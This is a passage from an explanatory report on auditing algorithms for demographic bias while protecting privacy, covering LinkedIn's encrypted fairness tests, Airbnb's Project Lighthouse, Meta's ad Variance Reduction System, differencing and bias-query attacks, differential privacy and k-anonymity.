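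The agency and the health service can also agree on a secret key and use it to turn each name into a code before they send anything. The statistics office would then see that the agency rejected applicant 7F3A, who belongs to a minority, without learning who the applicant is. The codes protect people only while the organisations keep their files apart, because the housing agency could use the key to match each code to an applicant if it obtained the joined file.

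This arrangement requires a lot of trust in the office, which has to count correctly, return totals instead of rows, delete the file and refuse to use it for anything else. A contract can require all of this, but while the office works, it still has a readable table of groups and outcomes that a court could demand.

The agency could instead remove or blur details in the joined records and give them to an auditor. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage, and found that minimising or anonymising individual records can greatly increase the error in measured disparities. Calculating totals from complete records in a protected setting may therefore be better than giving an auditor degraded ones.

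### How two LinkedIn teams match their records

In the LinkedIn system that Osoba and colleagues describe, two teams inside the company share the calculation without a third party. A responsible-AI team runs the fairness tests. It has members' IDs and the probability that each member belongs to each of six racial groups. Most of these probabilities come from BISG and some from LinkedIn's voluntary survey. The product team responsible for the ranking system being tested has member IDs, the system's scores and the outcomes, such as whether a member applied for a recommended job.

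The fairness team first changes a small share of the survey answers at random. It also slightly lowers the most confident probabilities, so nobody can pick out the survey answers by how certain they look.

The teams then have to match their records without showing each other their member lists. They use commutative encryption, in which two layers of encryption give the same result whichever team applies its layer first. Suppose a member's ID becomes a number *h*. The fairness team raises it to a secret power *a*, and the product team raises it to a secret power *b*. The order makes no difference:

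$$(h^{a})^{b} = (h^{b})^{a} = h^{ab}$$

LinkedIn does the equivalent calculation on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure on which nobody can feasibly undo it without the key. The exchange has five steps:

1. The fairness team encrypts its member IDs with one key and the race probabilities with another. It sends both to the product team and deletes its readable table.
2. The product team adds its own layer of encryption to the IDs, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
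3. The product team also encrypts its own member IDs and outcomes, and sends them to the fairness team.
4. The fairness team adds its layer to the product team's IDs. The IDs in both tables now have both layers, so the team can match rows about the same member.
5. The fairness team deletes the encrypted IDs and unlocks the race probabilities. It now has a table of readable probabilities beside outcomes it can't read.

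Without the shuffle, the fairness team could identify members by position, since it would receive the rows in the order it had sent them. Deleting the original table also helps prevent identification, because a rare surname in a small town produces a distinctive set of probabilities. A team that secretly kept the table could probably recognise some of the rows. It would learn that those members were part of the test, but not their outcomes.

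### Averaging encrypted outcomes

The fairness team now has to calculate each group's average outcome without reading any individual outcome. The product team encrypts the outcomes with the Paillier system, which allows simple arithmetic on encrypted numbers. If *E(x)* is the encrypted form of a number *x*, then:

$$E(x)\cdot E(y) = E(x+y) \qquad\qquad E(x)^{c} = E(c\,x)$$

Multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted form of their sum, and raising an encrypted number to a power multiplies the number inside by that power. The encryption is also randomized, so two encrypted 1s look different and the fairness team can't sort the rows by outcome.

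Here are three invented members. An outcome of 1 means the system recommended the member to a recruiter. The system works with whole numbers, so the fairness team multiplies each probability by ten to get a weight.

| Member | Chance of being Black | Weight | Outcome, which only the product team can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 8 | 1 |
| Ben | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 60% | 6 | 0 |

For Black members, the weighted estimator from the previous section divides the sum of weights times outcomes by the sum of weights. The fairness team calculates both sums in encrypted form:

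$$E(1)^{8}\cdot E(1)^{1}\cdot E(0)^{6} = E(9) \qquad\qquad E(1)^{8}\cdot E(1)^{1}\cdot E(1)^{6} = E(15)$$

Paillier encryption doesn't allow division, so the fairness team can't finish the calculation. It multiplies both encrypted totals by the same random number, say 37, and sends them to the product team. The product team decrypts them as 333 and 555 and divides the first by the second. The 37 cancels out, leaving a rate of 60%. For everyone else the weights are 2, 9 and 4, so the totals are 11 and 15 and the rate is 73%.

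The random number only partly hides the original totals from the product team, although Osoba and colleagues write that it prevents the team from learning them. The team could reduce 333/555 to 3/5 and work out that the totals were multiples of three and five. If the totals shared no common factor, the team could recover them exactly. But the totals cover a whole group, so they would show roughly how many of its members were in the test, not who they were.

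Some calculations need more than sums. If a test depends on whether a score is above a threshold, the product team makes that comparison before encrypting anything. To measure uncertainty, the fairness team typically repeats the encrypted calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the rows. Each team keeps its keys only in working memory and destroys them when the session ends, and the system deletes all data on individual members.

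### What LinkedIn found

LinkedIn has published results for two ranking systems. For one that ranks members, it compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, as a single group, with everyone else. It checked whether the lower-ranked of two people in neighbouring positions turned out to be the better match, which would suggest that the system had ranked someone too high or too low because of their group. LinkedIn found no statistically significant sign of this in the top six positions.

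The other system recommends items to members. LinkedIn compared recommendation quality across all six racial groups and again found no statistically significant difference. However, every group's score was below 80% of the score for the system's full test data. That would be impossible if the groups together made up the same population as that data. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the fairness test left people out.

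The test excludes everyone outside the United States, because BISG relies on US census tables. It also excludes residents of some US states because of local privacy laws. LinkedIn doesn't estimate those residents' race, but it also can't use this system to check whether its products treat them fairly.

LinkedIn's rule for declaring a disparity is also lenient. It requires that the groups' confidence intervals not overlap, but a difference can be statistically significant even when they do. Suppose one group's quality score is 70.0 and another's is 73.5, each with a margin of error of 2.0. The intervals overlap, since the first ends at 72.0 and the second starts at 71.5. But the margin of error for the difference is about 2.8, so the 3.5-point gap is statistically significant.

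The intervals don't allow for errors in BISG either. Members whose surname and zip code suggest no particular group count almost equally towards every group, which makes any gap between groups look smaller. Adding first names did not noticeably improve LinkedIn's estimates for members who had answered its survey. For these reasons, the two results are weak evidence that the systems treat racial groups equally.

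The encrypted arithmetic is accurate. LinkedIn tested its most complicated measure on 40,000 artificial searches with known answers, and every encrypted result was within 0.0003 of the right one. But the system took at least ten times as much work to test and debug as comparable software that runs in one place, because many faults appeared only when the two teams' programs exchanged data.

The system lets LinkedIn include members who never answered its survey in its estimates. In a sample of US members, it estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members held senior roles. An earlier analysis of survey respondents alone found 34.6% and 33.4%. The gap between the groups was similar, but respondents were evidently much more senior than members in general.

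### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb uses an outside partner instead of encrypted arithmetic. In 2020 it launched Project Lighthouse with Color Of Change, a racial justice organisation, to find out whether guests of different races have different experiences on its site. The project measures perceived race, since hosts see only a guest's name and photograph.

According to Osoba and colleagues, a third party estimates guests' race and an external organisation helps with the computation. Fortune (2022) instead reported that Airbnb itself determined race from first names and profile photographs. The difference matters for privacy because a partner can label photographs without knowing whether a host accepted the guest, and the analysts who study bookings don't need the photographs. If Airbnb did both jobs, only its internal rules would keep this information separate.

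Project Lighthouse also relies on k-anonymity, which makes each record match at least *k* − 1 others on details that could identify someone. A related rule, p-sensitivity, requires each set of matching records to contain at least *p* different values of the sensitive attribute. If every record in a set listed the same race, anyone who knew that a guest belonged to that set would also know the guest's race. Analysts can read these records, unlike LinkedIn's encrypted outcomes, but the records may be less detailed.

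Airbnb's main measure is how often a guest who clicks "Reserve" gets a confirmed booking. The first results came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests made in 2021. The company's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares those results with results for 2023.

| Guests perceived as | Booked successfully, 2021 | Booked successfully, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
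| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

The gap between Black and white guests' rates of failed booking requests nearly halved, from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023, but this partly reflects a general fall in failed bookings. Black guests' requests failed 1.46 times as often as white guests' in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) and 1.37 times as often in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%).

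Airbnb credits its changes with part of the improvement. Some hosts let guests book instantly only if every previous host had recommended them. Airbnb's analysis had found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, so it made reviews easier to get and relaxed the definition of a good record. It also made unanswered requests more visible to hosts. None of these changes required Airbnb to know a particular guest's race. But the company published no comparison with unaffected guests or hosts, so the figures don't show how much each change helped.

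### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) continuously measures a disparity and tries to reduce it. In June 2022 the US government accused Meta of using algorithms that discriminated in deciding which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case, Meta settled by paying a penalty of $115,054 and agreeing to build the VRS. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) announced the system's launch for US housing advertisements in January 2023. Meta extended it to advertisements for jobs and credit that October.

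The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the audience that the advertiser chose. "Variance" here means half the sum of the differences between the two, over all the groups *g*:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|\,\text{share of eligible audience}_g - \text{share of ad's views}_g\,\right|$$

If the eligible audience is 55% white, 20% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, while the advertisement's views are 63%, 13%, 14% and 10%, the differences add up to 16 points and the variance is half that, 8%. Meta's software can then adjust its bids to show the advertisement to particular users, bringing the two sets of shares closer. Both sets count views rather than people, and the eligible audience's shares reflect all the advertisements its members saw in the previous 30 days.

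Members state their own sex. Meta estimates race with BISG, using a 50% cut-off, and adds random noise to the totals for each race. Meta says the software that adjusts bids has no access to an individual's age, gender or estimated race. Guidehouse, a consultancy that reviewed the system, reports that Meta's user database contains no stated or inferred race data.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024. These are for housing advertisements with at least 300 views.

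| Measure | Share of ads that had to comply | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Guidehouse recalculated these figures and got exactly the same results as Meta. But it started from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, so the match mainly confirms Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse also ran Meta's procedure on artificial data and found that the results depended on the BISG cut-off. Meta had proposed Guidehouse as reviewer and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent.

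### Testing Meta's system from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's data. They bought pairs of identical advertisements for products such as golf, hair care and insurance, and labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. They used names from North Carolina's public voter file so that they would know the audience's race. They ran 36 pairs, half to test for differences by race and half by sex, and spent $20 on each advertisement.

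Without Meta's system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. This supports Meta's claim that the system works, but the test is partly circular because the researchers couldn't see the eligible audience's racial mix and estimated it by averaging the results of the advertisements run with the system on. The test therefore shows that the system pushes different advertisements towards a similar racial mix, but not that this mix matches the eligible audience's.

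With the system on, advertisements were distributed more evenly but reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.0%. For the hair-care advertisement, which Meta's software would otherwise show mostly to Black women, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups in four of six comparisons. In those four, it narrowed the disparity without giving either group a better chance of seeing the advertisement.

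The extension to jobs and credit appears to have achieved much less. When the researchers labelled the hair-care advertisement as housing, Black users accounted for about 43–44% of its views. Their share was 55–60% with a jobs or credit label and 60–65% with no label. The settlement set no targets for jobs and credit, so Meta was free to apply a weaker standard to them.

Imana and colleagues also point out that the settlement counts advertisements and views instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. Meta could also meet the race target while ignoring the largest 19% of advertisements. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. The researchers don't claim that Meta did this.

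### Which systems were still running in 2026

LinkedIn's is the only one of these systems with good evidence of continued use. In June 2026, Osoba and colleagues wrote that it was in production and was how LinkedIn measured racial fairness.

Airbnb's most recent published figures are for 2023, and in September 2026 it was still directing visitors to its 2024 report. The company may have kept measuring bookings without publishing the results, or it may have stopped measuring them.

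It is also unclear whether Meta still uses the system. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice gave June 27, 2026 as the end of the settlement's term. Court oversight and regular review were to last until the same date, according to the department's announcement of the targets. In July 2026 Austin's page carried no notice that Meta had switched the system off, but Meta had last updated the page in December 2023. If Meta still uses the system voluntarily, the experience with job and credit advertisements is a reason to ask what standard it now applies.

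### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Two other methods could let outsiders rely less on a company's own claims. One uses processors that can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor also signs a statement identifying the program, a step called attestation. An employer and a health service could each check that statement, then send their encrypted files to a program that returns only totals, as a trusted statistics office would.

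This is usually much faster than arithmetic on encrypted numbers, because the program works on unencrypted data once they are inside. But the parties have to trust the chip's design and its manufacturer. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the key that an Intel processor used to sign such statements. An attacker with that key could make an unprotected program look like a protected one. The parties also need someone competent to read the program's code, because attestation confirms which program is running, but not that it is harmless.

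A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a fairness audit, a company would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and test data, so that it can't change either later without detection. It could then prove that this model's impact ratio on these data is at least 0.80 without revealing either. An outsider can check the proof without trusting the company's arithmetic.

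Checking a proof is usually quick, but producing one takes far more computing than the original calculation, and the amount rises with the size of the model. Proofs are therefore more practical for a small credit-scoring model than for a large language model. A proof also covers only the model and data that the company committed to. It doesn't show that the company uses the same model on real applicants, or that the test data describe real people.

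### What encryption can't prevent

LinkedIn's method protects well against a curious employee, because the audit leaves behind nothing that a product manager could use to sort members by race. That partly answers the worry that routine audits make targeting easier. A thief who broke in after an audit would also find no table of racial data to steal, but could still take members' names and zip codes and run BISG on them.

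The method can't restrain LinkedIn itself. Both teams work for the company, which controls their software and the system where they exchange files. Managers could order the teams to keep their keys, skip the deletion or return results for very small groups. Because LinkedIn already has the names, locations and outcomes, managers could also bypass the encrypted system. The company has internal rules, including legal approval and minimum group sizes, but it can change them.

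Encryption protects more when the parties are independent and the company can't guess the attribute. Suppose a disability organisation knows which applicants are disabled, and an employer knows whom it rejected. Neither could recreate the other's data alone, so both would have to cooperate to misuse the data. In the EU, though, an employer relying on Article 4a would have to check whether sending disability data, even encrypted, breaks the rule against sharing it with other parties.

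Destroying the keys protects the records of past audits better than ordinary encryption does, because a court can't recover keys that no longer exist. But a court could order a new calculation while the company still has the underlying data. In LinkedIn's case, that data includes members' survey answers, which the company needs for future audits. An agency could also ask for the race probabilities of named people instead of a group average, and the company would have everything it needed to produce them. If an independent organisation held the group data, the agency would have to get an order against that organisation as well.

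False data are the hardest problem for an outside auditor. In the hiring example from the first section, the tool selected 80 of 400 applicants from group B, and the impact ratio was 0.67. Suppose the employer leaves 100 of B's rejected applicants out of the file before encrypting it. The encrypted calculation would then give B a selection rate of 80 out of 300, or 26.7%, and an impact ratio of 0.89. Every step of that calculation would be correct, and the auditor would be less likely to notice the missing applicants than with a readable file.

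Imana and colleagues similarly note that Guidehouse had limited means of checking the totals Meta supplied. They suggest that reviewers run their own test advertisements. An employer using a hiring tool could publish a fingerprint of each decision at the time and give the applicant a matching receipt. Rejected applicants could then check whether the audit had counted them, and an employer that dropped 100 of them would risk one finding out.

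## Publishing results without exposing individuals

A company uses software to recommend employees for promotion. Each month the company publishes how many members of each group are in each team and how many of them the software recommends. In January the software recommends four of the eight group A members in one team and one of the three group B members. In February Nadia joins the team and nothing else changes. The new report shows the same figures for group A, but one recommendation among four members for group B. Anyone who knows that Nadia is the only newcomer can compare the two reports and learn that she belongs to group B and that the software did not recommend her.

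Publishing only percentages would still reveal the newcomer's group. A's rate stays at 50% while B's falls from 33% to 25%, so the newcomer must be in B. Encrypted computation would not hide the group either, because it protects records during the calculation but then returns an exact result.

Researchers call this a differencing attack, and it can also work on a single report. If a company publishes figures for its whole workforce and for every department except legal, a reader can subtract the published departments' figures from the total to get the legal department's.

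### How questions about bias can reveal everyone's group

An organisation's own staff are among the people best placed to infer individuals' demographic data from audit results. In the arrangement that finance staff described to Andrus and colleagues, engineers build a model without seeing data on race, and a compliance team tests it. The engineers may then ask how large the gap between groups is for each version of the model. Hamman, Chen and Dutta showed in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (2022) that exact answers can reveal the group of everyone in the test data.

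Suppose the test data cover 90 members of A and 10 of B, and the compliance team reports A's acceptance rate minus B's. Engineers who want to know Sam's group can submit a model that accepts only Sam. The gap is then one of two numbers:

$$\text{Sam in A: } \frac{1}{90} \approx +1.1 \text{ points} \qquad\qquad \text{Sam in B: } -\frac{1}{10} = -10 \text{ points}$$

A model that accepts one person would look suspicious. The engineers could instead submit two ordinary models that make the same decision about everyone except Sam. If only the second model accepts Sam, the gap changes by the same +1.1 or −10 points. The two models would be almost equally accurate, so the compliance team would have little reason to object.

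Identifying all 100 people one at a time would take about 100 questions, but Hamman and colleagues needed far fewer. Each answer gives an equation that links the model's predictions, which the engineers know, to people's unknown groups. When one group is small, a technique called compressed sensing can search for the few people whose membership would explain all the answers. The researchers tried this on a public dataset about income, using only Black and white people, about 10% of them Black. They made slightly different versions of one model, with an average accuracy of about 86%. From answers about 40 versions, they identified the race of all 100 people in the test data, and from answers about 400 versions, that of all 1,000 people in a larger test. With only 25 answers, the method was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

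If an audit reports the size of a gap but not its direction, engineers can still sort people into two groups, and the smaller group is usually the minority. Rounding the reported rates protects people in large groups more than people in small ones, since one person changes the rate of a ten-member group by ten percentage points. A better defence is to use test data that the engineers don't have, because they need to know how each model treats each person to work out who belongs to which group. But this data may be less representative of the people the model will be used on.

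### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits both kinds of attack by adding random noise to results. Take two versions of a file, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's record. A method *M* for producing results is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *T* of possible results:

$$\Pr[M(D)\in T] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in T]$$

No result can then be more than *e* to the power of epsilon (ε) times as likely with one version as with the other. A smaller epsilon means more noise and more protection. Suppose an observer initially thinks Nadia is equally likely to belong to A or B. The table shows how confident a published result could make the observer.

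| Epsilon | How many times as likely a result can be | Highest confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4.5 | 90 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker will usually learn less. The limits hold even if the attacker already knows everyone else's record, as Nadia's teammates might.

The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to achieve this for a count. It adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and has a sharp peak at zero:

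$$\text{published count} = \text{true count} + \text{Lap}\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one person's record can change the true count. It is 1, because one person can change the number of selected members of B by at most one. With an epsilon of 1, a published value becomes 2.7 times less likely with each unit of distance from the true count. A published count of 84 is therefore 2.7 times as likely if the true count is 81 as if it is 80, which is the most the inequality allows.

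The noise sometimes produces impossible numbers, such as −1 people selected. The auditor can change that to zero without weakening the privacy guarantee, because doing so doesn't involve looking at the records again.

### Why the smallest groups are the hardest to audit

With an epsilon of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 people, however large the group is. Dividing this by the group's size gives the effect on its selection rate. The last column shows the sampling error, which exists even without added noise, for a group with a selection rate of 20%.

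| Members of the group | Standard deviation of the noise | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.07 points | 0.9 points |
| 200 | 0.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 7 points | 8.9 points |

For the group of 2,000, the noise added for privacy barely affects the result, because it is tiny compared with the sampling error. For the group of 20, the noise is nearly as large as the sampling error. If the tool selected four of the 20, there would be a 95% chance that the published count fell between one and seven, which gives a selection rate from 5% to 35%. If the majority's rate were 30%, readers could not tell whether the small group had done much worse or slightly better.

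The same thing would happen to the impact ratio of 0.79 for the 17 Native American women in New York City's worked example. Noise of one standard deviation would move the ratio to 0.63 or 0.95. These calculations also assume that the size of each group is public. If it isn't, the auditor has to add noise to the size as well.

The smallest groups, such as transgender employees or members of a minority sect, often have the most to fear from both discrimination and exposure. In a news release from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, Gary Howarth says that small groups "tend to stand out more" and may need more noise. Howarth helped write *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The Laplace mechanism gives members of every group the same formal protection, but adding more noise for small groups would make their results even less accurate.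 When the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, critics similarly argued that noise would make the figures less reliable for minorities in particular, as Partnership on AI's *Differentially Private Federated Statistics* recounts.

An auditor can combine small groups or pool several years of data to reduce the effect of the noise. But combining groups can hide a subgroup that fares badly, and pooling years means keeping sensitive records longer.

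### How repeated audits use up a privacy budget

Noise protects less if the auditor keeps publishing. If the company in the first example releases the same count every day with fresh noise each time, readers can average the results and will know the true count after a few months. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the epsilons, so twelve monthly reports with an epsilon of 1 each have a combined epsilon of 12. More complicated accounting can give a lower total when there are many reports, but the total still rises.

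An organisation can set a limit on total privacy loss, called a privacy budget, and divide it between reports. If a year's twelve reports share an epsilon of 1 equally, the noise in each has a standard deviation of about 17 people, compared with 1.4 if one report used the whole budget. An error of 17 people shifts the selection rate by 0.85 percentage points in a group of 2,000, which is tolerable, but by 85 points in a group of 20, which makes the result meaningless.

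Every table in a report also uses some of the privacy budget. A table that covers all racial groups uses twice as much as a single count, even if there are ten groups, because moving a person from one group to another lowers one count and raises another. Adding separate tables by sex, and by race and sex combined, uses more because the same person appears in all of them. If nothing important has changed since the last audit, the organisation can repeat the old noisy figure without using more of the budget.

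The budget becomes more expensive if the auditor adds noise to the gap instead of the counts. The Laplace mechanism has to allow for the worst possible file, in which a group has only two members and one person can change its rate by half. Hamman and colleagues calculate the sensitivity for *m* models and *n* people as:

$$\Delta = \frac{m}{2} + \frac{m}{n-1}$$

For one model, 100 people and an epsilon of 1, the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of about 72 percentage points. The researchers therefore propose a method that sets the noise according to the groups' actual sizes, with a safeguard so that the amount of noise doesn't reveal anyone's group. They report an average error of 1.2 points when answering 40 questions about 100 people with an epsilon of 10. But their formula gives typical noise of about 900 percentage points for that case. The experiment must have used less noise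 or measured error differently, which makes the remedy less convincing than the attack in their paper.

### Adding noise before collection

In the examples so far, an auditor sees the true records and adds noise to the totals, which is called central differential privacy. People have to trust the auditor, who holds a file that a thief could steal or a court could demand. In local differential privacy, each person's device adds the noise, and the auditor never receives a reliable answer from anyone.

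The usual method is randomised response, which survey researchers devised in the 1960s for embarrassing questions. Suppose 10,000 people say whether they belong to group B. With an epsilon of 1, each person's phone sends the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. Nobody can tell whether any one "yes" is true, but the auditor knows how often phones send the opposite answer and can correct the total. The corrected total has a standard deviation of about 96 people, compared with 1.4 for central noise with the same epsilon. An auditor could still estimate the size of a group of 2,000 reasonably well, but could not distinguish a group of 20 from the noise.

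LinkedIn applies randomised response to the race and ethnicity answers in its voluntary survey, as part of the encrypted system in the previous section. It uses an epsilon of 4.5 and six categories, so the chance of keeping an answer is:

$$\frac{e^{4.5}}{e^{4.5}+5} \approx \frac{90}{95} \approx 94.7\%$$

The system leaves 94.7% of answers unchanged and randomly changes the other 5.3% to one of the remaining five categories. This adds little noise. Suppose an observer thinks, based on a member's surname, that there is a 10% chance the member is Black. If the member's survey record lists their race as Black after this process, the chance rises to 91%.

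Even this small amount of noise can distort the data for a small group. If 1,000 members answer and ten belong to one category, about nine of those ten will keep that label, and about ten of the other 990 will receive it by mistake. More than half the people with the label would then be mislabeled, although an analyst could correct for this on average.

Osoba and colleagues accept that 4.5 is at the high end of what researchers consider strong protection on its own. They describe this protection as one layer among several, because LinkedIn also deletes individual records and destroys its keys after each session. The randomised response is mainly meant to stop someone from identifying survey respondents by comparing repeated tests.

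The noise alone gives members little protection. LinkedIn doesn't store the altered answers, so it presumably adds new noise to the originals for each test. An observer who could match a member's records from three tests would see the true answer at least twice 99% of the time. The system prevents this mainly by removing the information needed to match the records. The noise also gives no protection against LinkedIn, which already has the true answers, or against a court order for them. It covers only the members who answered the survey.

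Meta adds noise to totals instead. Osoba and colleagues consider noise at the input stage a stronger guarantee because it protects each answer before anyone combines it with other data. That is true if both systems use the same epsilon, but a large epsilon at the input stage can protect people less than a small one applied to totals.

### Apple's test for digital identity cards

Apple used a version of this approach that keeps the data on people's phones. Its IDs in Wallet feature lets residents of some US states store an identity card on an iPhone, and Apple wanted to know whether adding a card was harder for some groups than others. Apple discussed its design with the Partnership on AI, of which it is a member, and the Partnership held two meetings of experts on fairness and inequality. The Partnership's *Eyes Off My Data* reports their conclusions.

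Users choose whether to share demographic data for the test. Apple then sends approved questions to their phones, and analysts receive only combined, noisy answers. Users can withdraw at any time, and Apple can use their data for no more than 90 days. The central server holds no file of individual records that a thief could steal.

Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics* describes an epsilon of up to 1 as highly private, 2 to 10 as providing some privacy, and anything above 10 as providing little or none. On this scale, LinkedIn's 4.5 provides some privacy. The scale is a rough convention, and it seems generous for values near 10, since an epsilon of 10 allows an observer to become almost certain about an individual's data.

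The experts found no epsilon that suits every audit. A small epsilon adds more noise, which can make minorities invisible in the results, while a large one exposes people who already face more surveillance than most. The organisation recommends choosing epsilon to suit the people most at risk from the algorithm, and suggests that some small groups might prefer less noise if it let an audit detect bias against them. This is a reasonable argument for consulting a group, but a majority of its members can't really consent on behalf of someone who would be in danger if exposed.

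Limits on how long an organisation keeps data create a similar conflict. Partnership on AI describes an example with 500 users, 20 of whom belong to a small religious sect. If each person's data expire after 30 days, all 20 might have to agree to take part within the same month for the audit to measure their results. If only ten do, noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 people shifts their rate by 14 points. Keeping data for two years would include more of them, but each person's phone would respond to many more queries, making the phone easier to identify.

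The organisation also recommends a single limit for all the questions analysts ask in a month, instead of a limit for each question. This prevents them from narrowing their questions step by step until only one phone fits. But if the limit resets every month, a person who takes part for a year can lose twelve times as much privacy as the limit allows in one month.

The experts thought that stronger privacy might encourage more honest answers. Someone who lives where gay sex is a crime might state their sexual orientation if the answer never reached a central database. But they concluded that private statistics alone are not enough. Noise doesn't help a non-binary person whose only choices are male and female, and it doesn't make a company fix the bias it finds.

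### What a corrected model reveals about its training data

If a company finds bias, retrains its model and releases the new version, that model can also reveal information about people in its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's details enters them into the model and checks how confident the prediction is. Predictions tend to be more confident for people whose records were used in training. The attack reveals whether a person was in the training data. It doesn't reveal which group they belong to, but being in a dataset of defendants or hospital patients may itself be sensitive.

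*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) tests how five methods for reducing bias affect this risk. One method gives more weight in training to records from under-represented groups. The researchers used ten versions of six real datasets and one artificial dataset, and divided people by a trait such as race and by whether their outcome was favourable.

Members of the smallest subgroups were the most exposed, whichever method the researchers used. One record is 5% of the data on a group of 20 but 0.05% of the data on a group of 2,000, so removing a record from the smaller group changes the model more. None of the methods reliably reduced the risk. One that worked well for random forests, which combine many decision trees, did badly with single decision trees and neural networks. The methods changed overall accuracy by only 1–3%, but they changed accuracy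 for individual subgroups by up to 33%.

Training with differential privacy brought the attack close to random guessing in most cases, but some private models classified fewer than 5% of a subgroup correctly. Gaps between groups often narrowed, mainly because the models became worse for everyone, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would record an improvement.

The results for COMPAS, a widely used dataset about American criminal defendants, are harder to interpret. Suleymanov and colleagues compared five versions of a model, one with no fairness method and four that each used a different one. For white defendants with a favourable outcome, whom they describe as under-represented, differential privacy reduced the attack to chance level in only one version at an epsilon of 3 and in none at 5. Accuracy for these defendants fell by up to 49 percentage points. The researchers write that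 the other subgroups stayed protected, but their figures show that white defendants with an unfavourable outcome were unprotected in all five versions at an epsilon of 3 and protected in all five at 5.

A stronger guarantee should do the opposite. The researchers count a subgroup as protected only if the attack's success rate is within two percentage points of 50%, so a very small change can make a protected subgroup count as unprotected, or the reverse. The results show that protection can be uneven, but they don't show that the unprotected defendants faced a serious risk.

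Another study of COMPAS, *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026), found that the protected group was more exposed and worse served by privately trained models. It estimated exposure from overfitting, meaning how much more accurate a model is for people in its training data than for new people, rather than by running attacks. It also found that very strong privacy reduces this difference to almost nothing for every group, so the measure stops being informative.

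### Minimum group sizes and k-anonymity

Many organisations use simpler rules than differential privacy. The most common is to withhold any figure that describes fewer than a set number of people, as Statistics Netherlands did in the DUO audit. This rule is easy to explain and leaves the figures for large groups exact.

A minimum group size doesn't stop readers from working out a withheld figure by subtraction. If a report gives a total of 200 employees and shows groups of 120 and 73, the withheld group must have seven members, so the organisation has to withhold a second figure or remove the total. The rule can also fail across successive reports, even when a group is above the minimum in both. With a minimum of ten, a company could report 12 members of B in January and 13 in February, which would expose a newcomer as surely as in Nadia's team. Rounding both figures to the nearest ten would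 hide that change, but a rise from 14 to 15 would appear as a rise from 10 to 20.

The rule also leaves the smallest groups out of the published audit. A noisy figure for 20 people would be poor evidence, but the auditor could combine it with later figures. New York City's hiring rule instead requires employers to publish numbers even for these groups, which gives the people in them little protection.

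K-anonymity, which Airbnb uses to make each record match several others, can also fail when someone combines two releases that are safe separately. Suppose an employer gives an auditor a table in which, of the five women in their thirties from the north of the city, one is Muslim, one Christian, one Jewish and two not religious. A training college releases a similar table in which, of the five women aged 35 to 44 from the north, one is Muslim, one Hindu, one Sikh and two Buddhist. A colleague who knows that Leila is 37, lives in the north and appears in both tables can conclude that she is Muslim, the only answer found in both groups.

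Differential privacy handles this better because the epsilons of the two releases add up to a known limit on Leila's total privacy loss, whatever else the colleague knows. The employer and the college would both have to use it, though, and neither can control how much the other adds to that loss.

### Protecting a person but not a community

The guarantee limits the difference that one person's record can make. It protects several people together much less well, because epsilon is multiplied by the number of people. With an epsilon of 1, a household of four has an effective epsilon of 4. An observer who initially thinks it equally likely that all four belong to A or all four belong to B could become 98% certain which is true. For a community of 1,000, the guarantee sets no useful limit on how certain an observer could become.

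Suppose an audit of housing benefit finds 1,240 members of a minority in one neighbourhood and, after adding noise, publishes the number as 1,241. Nobody can tell from this whether a particular resident took part, but an official planning raids, or a gang looking for people to attack, learns where to go. The Census Bureau's tables of Arab ancestry by zip code would have been almost as informative with this much noise. This is expected, because the noise is designed not to interfere with analysis of groups, as Partnership on AI explains. Minimum group sizes don't help either, because a large community is far above any minimum.

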